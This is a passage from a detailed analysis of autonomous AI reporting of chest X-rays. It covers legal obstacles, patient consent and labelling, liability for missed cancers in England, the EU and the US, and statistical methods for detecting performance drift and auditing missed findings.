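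The Netherlands appears to take the strict view, according to Oxipit's case study on Leiden. The account is more believable because Oxipit would benefit from a looser rule, but it is still a company's summary of the law.

Norway isn't an EU member and has its own radiation rules. The Vestre Viken trust aims to use ChestLink without a radiologist's review. This suggests that the trust doesn't expect the law to prevent such use permanently, but it doesn't establish that the use would be lawful.

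### The United States

US states regulate the practice of medicine, so FDA authorisation doesn't determine who may interpret an X-ray. New York's Education Law, for example, includes diagnosing disease in that practice and restricts it to people with a licence or other legal authority.

A state medical board might well consider the software's report that a chest X-ray is normal to be a diagnosis, because it interprets the image. A hospital could argue that the software isn't practising medicine, any more than a blood analyser is when it measures a sample for the doctor who ordered the test and makes the diagnosis. The argument is weaker for chest X-rays than for blood tests, because a blood analyser only supplies a measurement.

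Medicare, the US federal insurance programme mainly for people aged 65 and over, adds another obstacle to autonomous reporting. Its conditions for hospitals require the radiologist or other practitioner who performs a radiology service to sign reports of his or her interpretations. Like IR(ME)R, this rule is written for human interpreters and does not mention autonomous software.

The other obstacle is payment. Medicare pays separately for taking an X-ray and for a physician's interpretation of it. If no physician interprets the image, nobody can claim the second fee, so a hospital that replaced its radiologists would save on salaries but lose that income. This could change, because Medicare already pays for autonomous retinal examinations under their own billing code, and an autonomous chest X-ray product would need a similar one.

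### Is a normal report an automated decision?

Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Nash and colleagues treat a clinical diagnosis as such a decision and conclude that patients must be able to opt out.

An opt-out may not be enough in the EU. In its 2023 SCHUFA judgment, the EU's Court of Justice treated Article 22 of the GDPR as a general prohibition with exceptions. Decisions based on health data are exempt only if the patient has given explicit consent or a law allows the processing for reasons of substantial public interest. Without such a law, a hospital would have to ask patients to opt in.

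Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaces Article 22 with new articles that relax the rule for most decisions. The Act keeps the restriction for significant decisions that use health data, so autonomous reporting would probably still need explicit consent or specific legal authority.

All this applies only if a normal report counts as a decision. A hospital could argue that the report only informs the general practitioner, who decides what to do. The SCHUFA case concerned much the same argument, because a German credit agency calculated scores and banks decided whether to lend. The court held that the score itself was an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it.

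A general practitioner who files a normal result without seeing the image draws strongly on the report. An emergency doctor who examines both the patient and the image relies on it less. No doctor makes the earlier decision about whether a radiologist will read the X-ray.

The effect on the patient must also be significant. A correct normal report changes little for the 34-year-old woman, but a wrong one could delay the 66-year-old smoker's cancer diagnosis. The hospital can't tell in advance which reports are wrong, so it would be safest to treat every report as a significant decision.

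A draft that a radiologist checks and signs is not a solely automated decision. But if radiologists approve drafts without looking at the images, a court might decide that the human involvement isn't meaningful. Data protection law, like radiation law, therefore gives hospitals a reason to make sure that radiologists actually review the images.

### What a choice would involve

The hospital would have to explain autonomous reporting before the X-ray and record the patient's choice with the request. If a patient declined, the software would then send the X-ray to a radiologist, whatever score it gave the image. X-rays of patients who can't choose, such as those who arrive unconscious, should also go to a radiologist by default. Patients who accept an AI report would still need a way to challenge it and have a person read the image.

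Patients who decline an AI report should not be moved to the back of the queue, or they would hardly have a free choice. The Care Quality Commission warns that people who don't understand AI may refuse care if nobody explains it clearly. Staff would need to explain that patients can decline the AI report and still have the X-ray.

Such a choice would reduce the time saved. In the earlier example, software that cleared 20,000 of 100,000 X-rays saved about 330 to 670 hours a year. If one patient in ten declined, radiologists would read 2,000 of those X-rays, and the saving would fall by 33 to 67 hours. If only one in 20 accepted, the total saving would be 17 to 33 hours a year.

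### What patients think

Nash and colleagues write that 80% of respondents to a recent Royal College of Radiologists survey supported AI in radiology, but only 5% endorsed autonomous AI. They cite a 2023 article by Borondy Kitts, *Patient perspectives on artificial intelligence in radiology*, in the Journal of the American College of Radiology. That article doesn't match the description of a Royal College survey, and the original survey remains untraced.

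Nash and colleagues also don't give the number of respondents, the wording of the question, or whether the respondents were patients. The wording matters a great deal because people who reject "autonomous AI" might accept software that reports only the clearest normal X-rays, especially if the alternative is a month's wait. They might also become more doubtful if told that about one in 400 of those reports could miss something serious. The 5% therefore isn't a reliable prediction of how many patients would accept autonomous reporting.

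The MHRA's commission consulted more than 12,000 people, including patients and clinicians, according to Eastern Eye's *Can rules built for stethoscopes and plasters keep up*. The Royal College of Radiologists' *RCR welcomes expert commission's blueprint for healthcare AI regulation* reports that the commission found broad public support for AI in healthcare, but only with strong safety standards, human oversight and openness about its use. This suggests many people would object to removing the radiologist, but it doesn't measure how many would object for normal chest X-rays.

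### What the label should say

Patients should know when no person has looked at their X-ray. Where the GDPR's rules on automated decisions apply, the hospital must tell them. The duty is less definite for drafts signed by a radiologist. The Care Quality Commission expects patients to have appropriate information about AI's role in their care, and Eastern Eye reports that the commission's proposals could give patients a right to know when AI is involved.

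Nash and colleagues want hospitals to label reports as AI-generated. That phrase alone is too vague, because it could also describe a draft that a radiologist has checked. The label on an autonomous report should state that nobody has looked at the image, and it should be short enough for people to read. For example:

> Computer software checked this chest X-ray and found no abnormality. No doctor or radiographer has read the image. The software can miss disease, including cancer. If your symptoms continue or get worse, contact the doctor who requested the X-ray. You can also ask for a radiologist to read it.

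The referring doctor needs more detail, some of which could be behind a link:

- the product and its version
- which minor findings, such as healed fractures, the software treats as normal
- whether it used earlier X-rays or the clinical information in the request
- the rate of serious misses per cleared study, preferably measured at that hospital
- how to get a radiologist's reading, and how long it takes

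The third item is especially important for the smoker with weight loss. A doctor who knows the software never processed the request is less likely to assume that someone has already considered whether the patient needs a CT scan.

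## Who is responsible for a missed finding?

Suppose the 66-year-old smoker's nodule is an early cancer. His chest X-ray is reported as normal, and a CT scan finds the tumour nine months later. A radiologist signed the report if the hospital used drafts, but no radiologist opened the image if it used autonomous reporting.

Legal liability determines who pays the patient compensation for a missed finding. It is separate from professional accountability, under which a doctor may have to answer to a regulator or employer, and from the hospital's duty to tell the patient about the error and arrange their care.

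No court is known to have decided a claim over a finding that an AI draft omitted or an autonomous report missed. According to the headline of A&O Shearman's *AI liability*, English law has no case law on harm from AI. Patients may already have made such claims, since most malpractice claims settle or take years. Until a court rules, lawyers have to reason from cases about doctors and ordinary products.

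### When a radiologist signed the draft

In England, a patient who sues for negligence has to prove that the defendant owed him a duty of care, fell below the required standard, and harmed him as a result. A radiologist clearly owes a duty to the patient whose X-ray she reports, so the dispute would be about the other two points.

Under *Bolam*, a 1957 case, a doctor is not negligent if a responsible body of doctors in the same field would have acted the same way. In 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, which the Ministry of Justice backs, published a statement on how existing law applies to harm from AI. *Bolam* still applies, according to Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026).

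The smoker would therefore need expert evidence that no responsible radiologist would have missed his nodule, which is difficult when the heart half hides it. If the experts agreed, the radiologist could hardly blame the draft, because she took responsibility for the text by signing it. She also couldn't share the blame with the software as she might with a colleague. HSF Kramer's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce consults on draft legal statement* explains that the taskforce's draft started from the premise that AI has no legal personality. On that premise, nobody can sue the software.

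He would also have to prove that the delay harmed him, which is hard under English law in cancer cases. In *Gregg v Scott* (2005), a doctor's negligence delayed a cancer diagnosis and cut the patient's chance of long-term survival from 42% to 25%. The patient lost because he would probably not have been cured even with prompt treatment. The smoker could therefore win full compensation if the delay cut his chance of a cure from 70% to 40%, but he would get nothing for the lost chance if it fell from 45% to 15%. The same rule applies whether he sues a radiologist, a hospital or a general practitioner for negligence.

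Nash and colleagues write that the instructions for commercial radiology AI typically assign responsibility for all resulting decisions to the healthcare professional who uses it. These instructions can't determine a doctor's legal duties, but they would help a patient bring a claim against a radiologist who signed a draft without opening the image. They would also help the manufacturer argue that nobody should have relied on the draft alone.

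### Is it fair to blame a hurried reviewer?

Suppose a careful look at an image takes 60 seconds, but the hospital expects radiologists to sign 100 drafts an hour, or one every 36 seconds. A heavy workload doesn't normally lower the standard of care a patient can expect. But if the pace makes a proper review impossible, the patient can argue that the hospital ran an unsafe system, and most of the blame then belongs with whoever set the pace.

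The radiologist can still work more slowly, refuse to sign, or report the problem, and British doctors have a professional duty to raise concerns about patient safety. Blaming her is fair if she had time to look and didn't, but much less fair if she had warned the hospital and it kept the target. The software's log could help either side, since it would show how long she had the image open and how many drafts were waiting.

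An NHS radiologist would rarely pay compensation herself. Her trust is normally liable for its employees' negligence, and NHS Resolution, which handles claims against the health service in England, indemnifies the trust. Under its guidance, the indemnity covers AI used in the care of NHS patients, even if staff use it outside approved processes. It does not cover the defence of criminal charges of gross negligence after a wilful departure from those processes. A doctor who signs drafts without reading them is therefore more likely to lose her reputation or registration than to pay compensation.

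The Medical Protection Society, which defends doctors in such cases, warned in June 2026 that clinicians could bear all the legal responsibility for a defective AI system. According to New Law Journal's *Medics ring alarm on hidden clinical negligence cost of AI*, the society blames product law, which doesn't clearly define AI systems as products. The society has an interest in protecting its members, but its legal point is sound, and British and EU law now differ on this point.

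### What a claim against the manufacturer would need

If ChestLink had cleared the smoker's X-ray, Oxipit could not argue that a radiologist should have checked it. According to ChestLink's entry in the EU device database, as copied on the website Beudamed, no trained radiologist reports on the studies it clears. The entry also gives the software's purpose as detecting "actionable" findings, which clearly include a nodule that needs a CT scan.

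The EU's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) treats software as a product, whether a hospital installs it or uses it over the internet. The directive covers products marketed from 9 December 2026. A patient claiming against the manufacturer has to prove that the software was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused it, but doesn't have to prove that the manufacturer was careless.

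The hard part is proving that the software is defective. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the law requires or that the public can rightly expect. The smoker would argue that people expect software that reports alone to find a tumour. The manufacturer would answer that no reader finds every nodule, and that software is working properly if it misses a serious finding in one of every 400 X-rays it clears, as its tests predicted. So even when liability does not depend on fault, a manufacturer is not liable for every miss, and nobody yet knows what miss rate a court would accept.

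Some of the directive's details favour the patient. A warning that the software can miss cancer would not be enough to make an unsafe product safe. If a product is meant to prevent harm, as a smoke alarm is, the court must consider its failure to do so. But the existence of a better product doesn't by itself prove a defect, so the smoker couldn't win just by showing that a competitor's software finds his nodule.

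The directive also makes the facts easier to establish. Once the smoker shows that his claim is plausible, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, such as the score his X-ray received and the tests behind the threshold. If the manufacturer refuses, the court presumes the software was defective. The court must also presume a defect, a causal link, or both if technical complexity makes them excessively difficult to prove and the smoker shows they are likely. The directive gives machine learning and innovative medical devices as examples of such complexity. The manufacturer can try to rebut each presumption.

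National versions of the directive may differ on this point. Lanphear, Speier and Vandenberghe (2026) found that Finland and Sweden had dropped the word "excessive" from their drafts, which could make the presumption easier to obtain there. By September 2026, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania (Oxipit's home country) had finished writing the directive into national law.

A patient could use the same rules against the maker of a drafting tool. Suppose an update makes the software write "The lungs are clear" for X-rays with nodules it used to describe. If the radiologist also misses a nodule, that doesn't reduce what the manufacturer owes the patient, and no contract with the hospital can take away the patient's claim. National law may let the manufacturer recover part of the money from the hospital. The manufacturer might also argue that report text is information, which the directive does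 not treat as a product. That argument seems weak, because the patient's complaint is about the software that produced the text.

ChestLink may fall outside the new rules for now. It reached the market in 2022, and products already on sale stay under the 1985 directive, which doesn't mention software. Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* notes that a substantial modification or update can bring an existing product under the new rules. The smoker's rights could therefore depend on which version of ChestLink processed his X-ray.

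National law still governs claims that someone *used* AI carelessly, as *The EU's Approach To AI Liability* (Micallef Grimaud, 2026) explains. The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 to make fault easier to prove in such cases, but withdrew it in 2025. In an October 2026 debate, Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for the proposal's return, while centre-right members opposed them (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*).

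Britain still relies on the Consumer Protection Act 1987, which puts the original EU directive into British law. It also imposes liability without fault, but its application to software is uncertain. The Law Commission's *Product liability* proposes to include software and AI systems and to add a presumption of defect where proof is exceptionally difficult. The consultation runs until January 2027 and the final report should follow late that year, so a change in the law is some way off. Northern Ireland has to adopt the new EU directive, according to CMS's *Transposition Time Updates*, so patients there may soon have stronger claims than patients in Great Britain.

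### The hospital and the choice of threshold

The smoker could argue that the hospital was careless in choosing, testing or running the software, for example because it skipped the trial on its own X-rays or kept using a version after learning of a fault. He would also have to show that proper care would have changed his report.

In England, an NHS trust may also be liable. Trusts owe their patients a non-delegable duty of care, so a trust stays responsible for treatment it passes to someone else. Clyde & Co conclude that this duty applies to trusts that use AI. But a trust breaches it only if the care was negligent, and the courts haven't decided what counts as negligence when software reads the X-ray.

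A court could compare the software's report with what a competent radiologist would have written. The smoker would then be in much the same position as if a radiologist had signed the report. Or the court could ask only whether the trust had chosen and run the software carefully, in which case he might lose even if any radiologist would have seen the nodule. The first approach is fairer, because a patient shouldn't have weaker rights when the trust uses software instead of a radiologist to read his X-ray.

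All this is hypothetical in Britain as long as official guidance rules out autonomous reporting. A trust that used autonomous reporting anyway would struggle to defend the practice as responsible.

An image's score can show whether the person who set the threshold contributed to a particular miss. In the invented hospital, raising the threshold from 0.10 to 0.20 increased the misses from 3 to 15 per 1,000 X-rays. If the smoker's image scored 0.08, the software would have cleared it at either setting. If it scored 0.15, the software cleared it only because the department lead had raised the threshold, but the smoker would still have to prove that no responsible lead would have chosen 0.20 on the evidence available. In practice, he would sue the hospital as the lead's employer.

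Changing the threshold can also alter the hospital's legal role. Under the EU directive, anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control and then puts it into service counts as its manufacturer. A setting within the range the manufacturer allows shouldn't have this effect, but one outside it might if it adds a risk the manufacturer had not foreseen.

### The doctor who relied on the report

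General practitioners normally act reasonably when they rely on a hospital's report. To win a claim against his general practitioner, the smoker would have to prove that no responsible one would have failed to investigate further. He would have a much stronger case if he had come back after six weeks, still coughing and now losing weight, and the doctor had sent him home because the X-ray had been reported as normal.

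A label stating that nobody had read the image would make that decision harder to defend. Under the EU directive, the doctor's mistake wouldn't reduce a manufacturer's liability to the patient, but the patient's own negligence could, for instance if he ignored a letter asking him to come for a CT scan.

### How FDA authorisation affects American claims

In the United States, patients can sue both doctors and device makers, mostly under state law. In a malpractice case, the smoker would have to show, usually through expert witnesses, that the radiologist fell below the professional standard and harmed him as a result. Some states, unlike England, compensate patients for losing a chance of survival that was already below 50%. To win a case against the manufacturer, he would typically have to prove that the software's design was defective or its warnings inadequate.

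FDA authorisation protects some manufacturers from claims that a device needed a safer design or better warnings. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that premarket approval blocks most such claims under state law. It had decided in *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996) that clearance through the 510(k) route generally does not. The law is less settled for devices authorised through the De Novo route.

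A patient injured by an autonomous product with premarket approval could therefore have fewer legal options than one injured by a drafting tool with ordinary clearance. If the autonomous software missed a cancer, the patient might have no radiologist to sue and little hope of suing the manufacturer. The justification for limiting suits against the manufacturer is that the FDA has examined the approved device more closely.

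Clearance doesn't settle who pays for a missed finding, either. In a 510(k) clearance letter, the FDA says that its device centre does not evaluate information related to contract liability warranties. If a manufacturer promises to cover a hospital's losses, the hospital has to check that promise itself.

### What mock jurors decided

American malpractice cases often go before juries, so researchers have tested how ordinary people judge a radiologist who used AI. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment with more than 1,300 participants and two invented lawsuits. In one, a radiologist missed a brain bleed in a stroke patient. In the other, the radiologist missed a chest abnormality, and the resulting delay led to the patient's death.

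Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes an experiment that randomly assigned participants to one of five versions of a case in which a radiologist missed an abnormality. One version didn't mention AI, and the other four varied what participants learned about it. Participants were less likely to hold the radiologist liable when the AI had also missed the abnormality than when the AI had found it. Telling them the AI's error rate also made them more lenient. A radiologist who overrules a correct AI could even be worse off than one who makes the same mistake without AI.

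If the draft and the radiologist both missed the smoker's nodule, jurors would probably be more forgiving than if the draft had reported it and the radiologist had deleted it. This gives radiologists a reason to agree with the software. Those who fear a lawsuit might keep a finding they believe is false, and order a CT scan the patient doesn't need, because deleting the finding would look bad if it turned out to be true.

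The same team then tested whether the radiologist's way of working matters. In *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, 282 participants read about a 50-year-old patient whose CT scan the radiologist called normal, although the AI had flagged a brain bleed. According to AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026), doctors then gave the patient a clot-dissolving drug, which worsened the bleeding and left permanent damage. Half the participants read that the radiologist had looked at the scan once, after the AI had flagged it, and the others read that the radiologist had looked at it twice, first without the AI's result and then with it.

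Participants sided with the patient less often after the double read, although the error and the harm were identical. Recording a verdict before opening the draft may therefore protect radiologists in court as well as help them catch mistakes. But with about 140 people in each group, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of at least roughly 17 percentage points, so it gives only a rough idea of the effect's size.

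The participants also decided from a short written case, without lawyers or expert witnesses. In England, judges rather than juries decide almost all negligence claims. The defendant in both experiments was a radiologist, so they don't show how jurors would treat a hospital that had removed the radiologist.

### A manufacturer that accepted liability

The maker of IDx-DR, an autonomous test for diabetic eye disease, has said it would accept liability for the software's performance. This is a useful precedent because it shows that a company can sell an autonomous test without passing the risk to the clinic. But such a promise is easier to make for a test of one disease than for software that reports chest X-rays, which can show many.

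The cost of the promise for chest X-rays can be roughly estimated. At the miss rates from the Birmingham study and from Storey and colleagues, clearing 20,000 X-rays a year would add 30 to 50 serious misses. Suppose one miss in 100 led to a successful claim of £100,000. Claims would then average £30,000 to £50,000 a year, or about £2 for each cleared X-ray. If one miss in ten led to such a claim, they would average £300,000 to £500,000 a year, several times the £23,000 to £94,000 of radiologists' time that the software would save. The claim rates and the £100,000 are invented, so a hospital should repeat the calculation with real figures before it accepts the risk itself.

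ChestLink's contract terms and insurance do not appear to be public. The EU's Medical Device Regulation requires manufacturers to have enough financial cover for their potential liability, in proportion to the device's risk and the size of the company, but that doesn't establish who would pay if ChestLink missed the smoker's nodule. Clyde & Co's *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* (2025) advises careful thought about liability and indemnity in AI contracts. A hospital should ask whether the manufacturer will cover claims over misses within the expected rate, since a promise limited to defects might exclude most of them, and whether it has the money or insurance to pay.

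### Does autonomy leave nobody responsible?

Nash and colleagues point out that no established framework assigns responsibility for AI errors, and that some people would hold the manufacturer responsible and others the hospital. Despite this gap, the patient could sue both, and perhaps his general practitioner.

The more serious worry is that every claim could fail, leaving the smoker with a late cancer diagnosis and no compensation. The software may have performed as its tests predicted, the hospital may have run it carefully, and the general practitioner may have had good reason to trust the report. The smoker could also go uncompensated if a radiologist had signed the report, because missing a faint nodule often isn't negligent. Autonomous reporting makes the problem worse mainly if a court considers only how carefully the hospital ran the software, and not whether a radiologist would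 have seen the nodule.

Some countries rely less on finding fault. Norway has a public scheme that can compensate patients for failures in care even when nobody is to blame. The EU directive also allows member states to use compensation schemes when no liable party can pay. Such a scheme would suit autonomous reporting because the misses are rare and partly predictable. The hospital or manufacturer could fund it with a small charge on each cleared X-ray.

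The complaint that sign-off makes the radiologist take the blame for the software's errors is partly right. Instructions name her as the responsible person, and in Britain the patient may find her employer easier to sue than the software company. Her signature mostly moves blame to her, without making the patient safer, unless the hospital gives her enough time, shows her the whole image and lets her reject the draft without penalty.

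The two approaches differ most in professional accountability. A regulator can investigate the radiologist who signed a report and restrict her practice if she is unsafe, but it can't do that to software. With autonomous reporting, the nearest equivalent is the doctor who approved the software's use, so a hospital should name that doctor before the first report goes out.

### Telling the patient

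The smoker should be told what happened without having to win a lawsuit. In England, care providers have a legal duty of candour. When an error in care seriously harms a patient, they must tell the patient, apologise and give a truthful account. An apology doesn't by itself admit liability, so the hospital doesn't need to wait until liability is settled.

If a radiologist signed the draft that missed a finding, she can look at the image again and explain how she reached her conclusion. When the report was autonomous, the hospital must start by having a radiologist read the X-ray, perhaps for the first time. The hospital can tell the patient which version of the software cleared the image and what score the software gave, but probably not why it missed the finding. The hospital should also have a radiologist check other X-rays that the same fault may have affected.

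## How would errors be found once radiologists no longer see the images?

A hospital can tell the smoker about his missed tumour only if someone discovers the error. With most imaging AI, people find such errors when the radiologist and the software disagree. For example, the software calls an X-ray normal, the radiologist describes a nodule, and someone investigates. Chow, Lee and Wu (2025) interviewed 16 radiologists in Europe and the United States for *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology* and found that the most common way to monitor AI was to compare its results with radiologists' reports afterwards.

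An X-ray cleared by AI alone has no radiologist's report to compare with the AI's, so Nash and colleagues warn that the usual discrepancy audits would no longer be possible. A miss may be discovered only when the patient falls ill. In LungIMPACT, patients with lung cancer whose X-ray had looked normal to both the radiologist and the AI waited a median of 177 days for their diagnosis. If software began to miss tumours in January, the hospital might not learn of half of them until July or later.

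### What causes drift

Drift is a change over time in the images a system receives or in how well it handles them. A threshold is safe only while new X-rays resemble those the developer or hospital used to set it. *Automatic correction of performance drift under acquisition shift in medical image classification* states this assumption explicitly. A new X-ray machine can violate this assumption by producing images with different contrast or sharpness.

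In *Post-deployment monitoring and safety reporting of AI medical imaging devices* (2026), the Royal College of Radiologists describes a breast screening site that upgraded the software on its mammography system. The false alarms that followed were too many to overlook. The AI flagged nearly half of all studies for recall, three times as many as before, until staff set a new threshold.

When software clears X-rays, a downward shift in scores is more dangerous than an upward one, and managers could mistake it for a sharp rise in productivity. Suppose a new machine halves every score in the invented hospital with 300 abnormal and 700 normal studies. A threshold of 0.10 now works as 0.20 did before, so the software clears 49.5% of studies instead of 28.3% and misses 15 abnormal ones instead of 3.

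A change in referrals, such as a new chest clinic sending patients, can also raise the miss rate per cleared study, because more of the X-rays will be abnormal. A model may classify an X-ray as normal if it shows a new disease that wasn't in the training data.

An update to the AI can also change its results. The Royal College of Radiologists gives the example of software that measures lung nodules on CT. When staff ran the old and new versions on the same scans, the nodule counts differed in 80% of cases. In about 20% of patients, the difference in measured size was large enough to change the follow-up. A hospital can run the same comparison for chest X-rays before it accepts an update.

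### Weekly checks

The simplest check is to track the share of X-rays that the software clears. A hospital group that takes 100,000 X-rays a year takes about 1,900 a week. If the software normally clears 20%, chance alone would keep most weeks between 18% and 22%, so a jump to 28% would stand out immediately.

The same chart would not show a rise in serious misses. At a miss rate of 0.25% of cleared studies, the group has about one serious miss a week. If the rate doubled, the software would clear about one more X-ray a week, which is far too small a change to notice on the chart.

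Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues tested a more sensitive method on two commercial chest X-ray products in *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* (2026). They ran old X-rays from two NHS trusts through the software as if they were live cases. For each finding, they estimated how often the AI should report it in patients of a given age and sex, and then kept a running total of the evidence that this frequency had changed.

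The same method could track how often the software clears X-rays. Suppose it should clear a patient's X-ray with a probability of 20%, which is odds of 1 to 4. Doubling those odds would raise the probability to 33%. Clearing the X-ray therefore adds ln(0.33/0.20), or about 0.51, to a running total, and not clearing it adds ln(0.67/0.80), or about −0.18. The total tends to fall if the odds are unchanged and to rise if they have doubled. An alarm sounds when the total crosses a limit.

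Most findings were stable at the trust where this analysis was possible, and the few alarms may have been due to chance, because the researchers tested many findings without correcting for the number of tests. They could not analyse the other trust because the platform had deleted that trust's raw data after 30 days. Hospitals that use autonomous reporting would have to keep scores and software versions for years, since a cancer can take much longer than 30 days to appear.

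Luis and colleagues also looked for unusual images, and about 90% of the 78 they flagged had a real problem, mostly poor positioning. Selby, González Solares and colleagues developed and tested similar tools with data from 39 centres in seven countries in *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* (2025). Such checks could have prevented some of red dot's errors, a quarter of which involved inadequate images, but they would not help with a faint nodule on a technically sound X-ray.

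### Re-reading a sample

Nash and colleagues suggest measuring misses directly by having radiologists report a random selection of the X-rays the AI has called normal. This is difficult because serious misses are rare. Storey and colleagues found them in 0.25% of cleared studies, so a radiologist who re-read 1,000 would find two or three on average. If the true rate had doubled to 0.5%, the average would be five.

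An audit of 1,000 autonomous reports can't reliably distinguish a miss rate of 0.25% from one of 0.5%. At 0.25%, about one audit in nine would find five or more misses by chance, and at 0.5%, about one in eight would find two or fewer. Even an audit that found none would be consistent with a rate as high as 0.3%, by the rule of three.

The next table shows what larger audits could achieve if the software clears 20,000 X-rays a year and saves 330 to 670 hours. The alarm level is the lowest number of misses that keeps the chance of a false alarm below 5% when the true miss rate is 0.25%.

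| Cleared X-rays re-read | Average misses at 0.25% | Average misses at 0.5% | Alarm level | Chance of detecting a doubled rate | Reading time (share of the time saved) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.5 | 5 | 6 | 38% | 17–33 hours (5%) |
| 2,000 | 5 | 10 | 10 | 54% | 33–67 hours (10%) |
| 4,000 | 10 | 20 | 16 | 84% | 67–133 hours (20%) |
| 8,000 | 20 | 40 | 29 | 97% | 133–267 hours (40%) |

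A reasonably reliable audit would therefore take about a fifth of the saved time, or two-fifths if two radiologists read each X-ray. It would also be slow. If the hospital spread the 4,000 X-rays over a year and the rate of serious misses doubled at the start, patients could suffer 50 extra misses before the audit was complete.

A small hospital could not rely on re-reading a sample. If it takes 20,000 chest X-rays a year, the AI would clear only 4,000, and the hospital would have to re-read all 4,000. Ten such hospitals with the same product could re-read 400 each and combine the results, but the combined figure might hide a fault that affected only one of them, such as a badly adjusted X-ray machine.

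Existing audits are much smaller than this. The NHS test in *Accuracy of an artificial intelligence-enabled diagnostic assistance device* included only 348 cleared X-rays. If 0.25% of cleared X-rays contained a serious miss, a sample that size would include fewer than one on average.

Radiologists may re-read the X-rays less carefully if they know that the AI has already called all of them normal. The hospital should therefore mix these X-rays into the ordinary worklist without a label.

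A second AI could reduce the work by choosing which cleared X-rays a radiologist re-reads. Topff and colleagues used software similarly to check radiologists' reports. Comparing several products can also reveal drift. *Ensuring Real Time Reliability* (2024) ran three commercial products on 3,993 chest X-rays from one clinic, and two of them began to disagree more after COVID-19 arrived. But the second AI would not flag a nodule that it and the reporting AI both miss, so the hospital would still need to re-read some X-rays at random.

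### Following patients to a diagnosis

Hospitals can also search their records for patients who had a cleared X-ray and later had an abnormal CT scan, returned to the emergency department, or appeared in a cancer registry. LungIMPACT traced lung cancer diagnoses after 93,326 chest X-rays, which shows that this is feasible on a large scale.

This needs little reading time. The trial's AI had classified the X-ray as normal in 55 of the 558 patients with lung cancer. At that rate, a hospital group taking 100,000 X-rays a year would have about 60 to review, which would take a radiologist a few hours. Software with a more cautious threshold should leave fewer.

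A radiologist must still review each old image, because some tumours will not have been visible on the X-ray. Knowing the diagnosis makes a faint shadow easier to see, so the reviewer should see these X-rays mixed with others from patients without cancer. The search also misses patients who move away or never have a scan. Some results arrive quickly. The Danish man whose pneumonia ChestLink missed had a CT scan five hours later, and a weekly search for such scans would have found him.

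Incident reports depend on someone noticing the error and taking the time to report it. The Royal College of Radiologists asks hospitals to report harm and near misses through the MHRA's Yellow Card scheme, whether or not the manufacturer is involved. Nash and colleagues think such reports are unlikely to be enough, because staff report few problems with medical devices. A general practitioner who learns of the smoker's cancer nine months later may not know that software reported his X-ray.

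Error reports are still useful for finding patterns. If 20 hospitals with the same product each report a missed tumour behind the heart, the software probably tends to miss tumours there. A single hospital would see only its own case and could mistake it for bad luck, which is a good reason for the college's advice to share audit findings across the NHS.

### Does reliable drift detection exist?

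Warren Gefter, who argued against full autonomy in the RSNA debate, doesn't think hospitals can monitor autonomous AI well enough. AuntMinnie quotes him saying it would need continuous, real-time drift detection and alerts of the highest reliability, "which, frankly, do not exist currently".

Monitors can raise an alarm when nothing is wrong. *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?* (Badea, Rotaru and colleagues, 2026) showed this with two public chest X-ray models. The researchers altered the models' internal representation of the images without changing the predictions. A monitor that tracked this representation raised an alarm in all six tests, while one that tracked the models' outputs raised none. Neither model had met the researchers' own accuracy standard, so the experiment is better evidence about monitors than about commercial products.

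Monitors can also be too slow. Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, studied 239,235 chest X-rays from a Canadian hospital group before and after COVID-19 appeared. The model's overall accuracy hardly changed, and their best detector picked up the new disease only after a delay. When they increased the proportion of men in another test, the detector never detected the change with samples of 500 images, and with samples of 4,000 it did so only after a 40% increase. A hospital that takes 90 chest X-rays a day, like the one in Leiden, would need more than six weeks to collect 4,000.

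The main reply to Gefter is that clearing normal X-rays is easier to monitor than writing full reports. He accepts that AI does well on narrow tasks such as identifying normal X-rays. Clearing software makes one decision per X-ray, so a hospital can track one rate and audit one kind of error, whereas a full report contains many statements that can each be wrong. *How to Monitor AI in Radiology*, Balci's blog post for a company that sells monitoring software, gives an example from the radiologist Geraldine Dean, whose team monitored a neurological AI that produced more than 100 findings per case. Human reviewers were still working through 100,000 cases after 64 days, while a language model extracted the findings in three days.

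The reply is convincing for sudden faults, such as a new machine that changes how many X-rays the software clears. It is much weaker for a gradual rise in missed nodules, because the weekly clearance rate won't show it and an audit may take a year to find it. Gefter's objection therefore still applies to these missed nodules, which are the errors that matter most.

Hospitals can partly compensate by taking extra care when they know something has changed. After installing a new X-ray machine, they could have radiologists read everything from it until they have tested the threshold. Simulation may also help them prepare. In *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models* (2026), tests on simulated scanner changes closely predicted real changes in performance (a correlation of 0.93, against 0.30 for the best conventional method). Neither precaution helps with a change that nobody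 knows about.

### What edits reveal about drafts

When drafts need sign-off, a radiologist looks at every image, so each edit provides feedback on the model. If a new machine caused the model to report collapsed lungs that weren't there, radiologists would be deleting those findings within hours. SIIM's *Effective Strategies for Post-Production Monitoring of AI Algorithms in Radiology* describes a team exploring how to automate such checks with software that compares AI results with the radiologist's conclusion.

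Feedback from radiologists' edits is biased because a mistake the radiologist accepts looks the same in the records as a correct draft. If radiologists make fewer edits over time, the drafts may have improved or the radiologists may have become less careful.

In a study by Luis and colleagues, four readers at each of two trusts accepted or rejected AI results in ten sessions over three months. Agreement stayed at about 72% at one trust but rose from about 70% to 83% at the other, according to the researchers' statistical model. The readers at the second trust were more junior and did the reviews alongside their clinical work. Without a reference standard, the researchers could not tell whether these readers had learned when to trust the AI or had developed automation bias.

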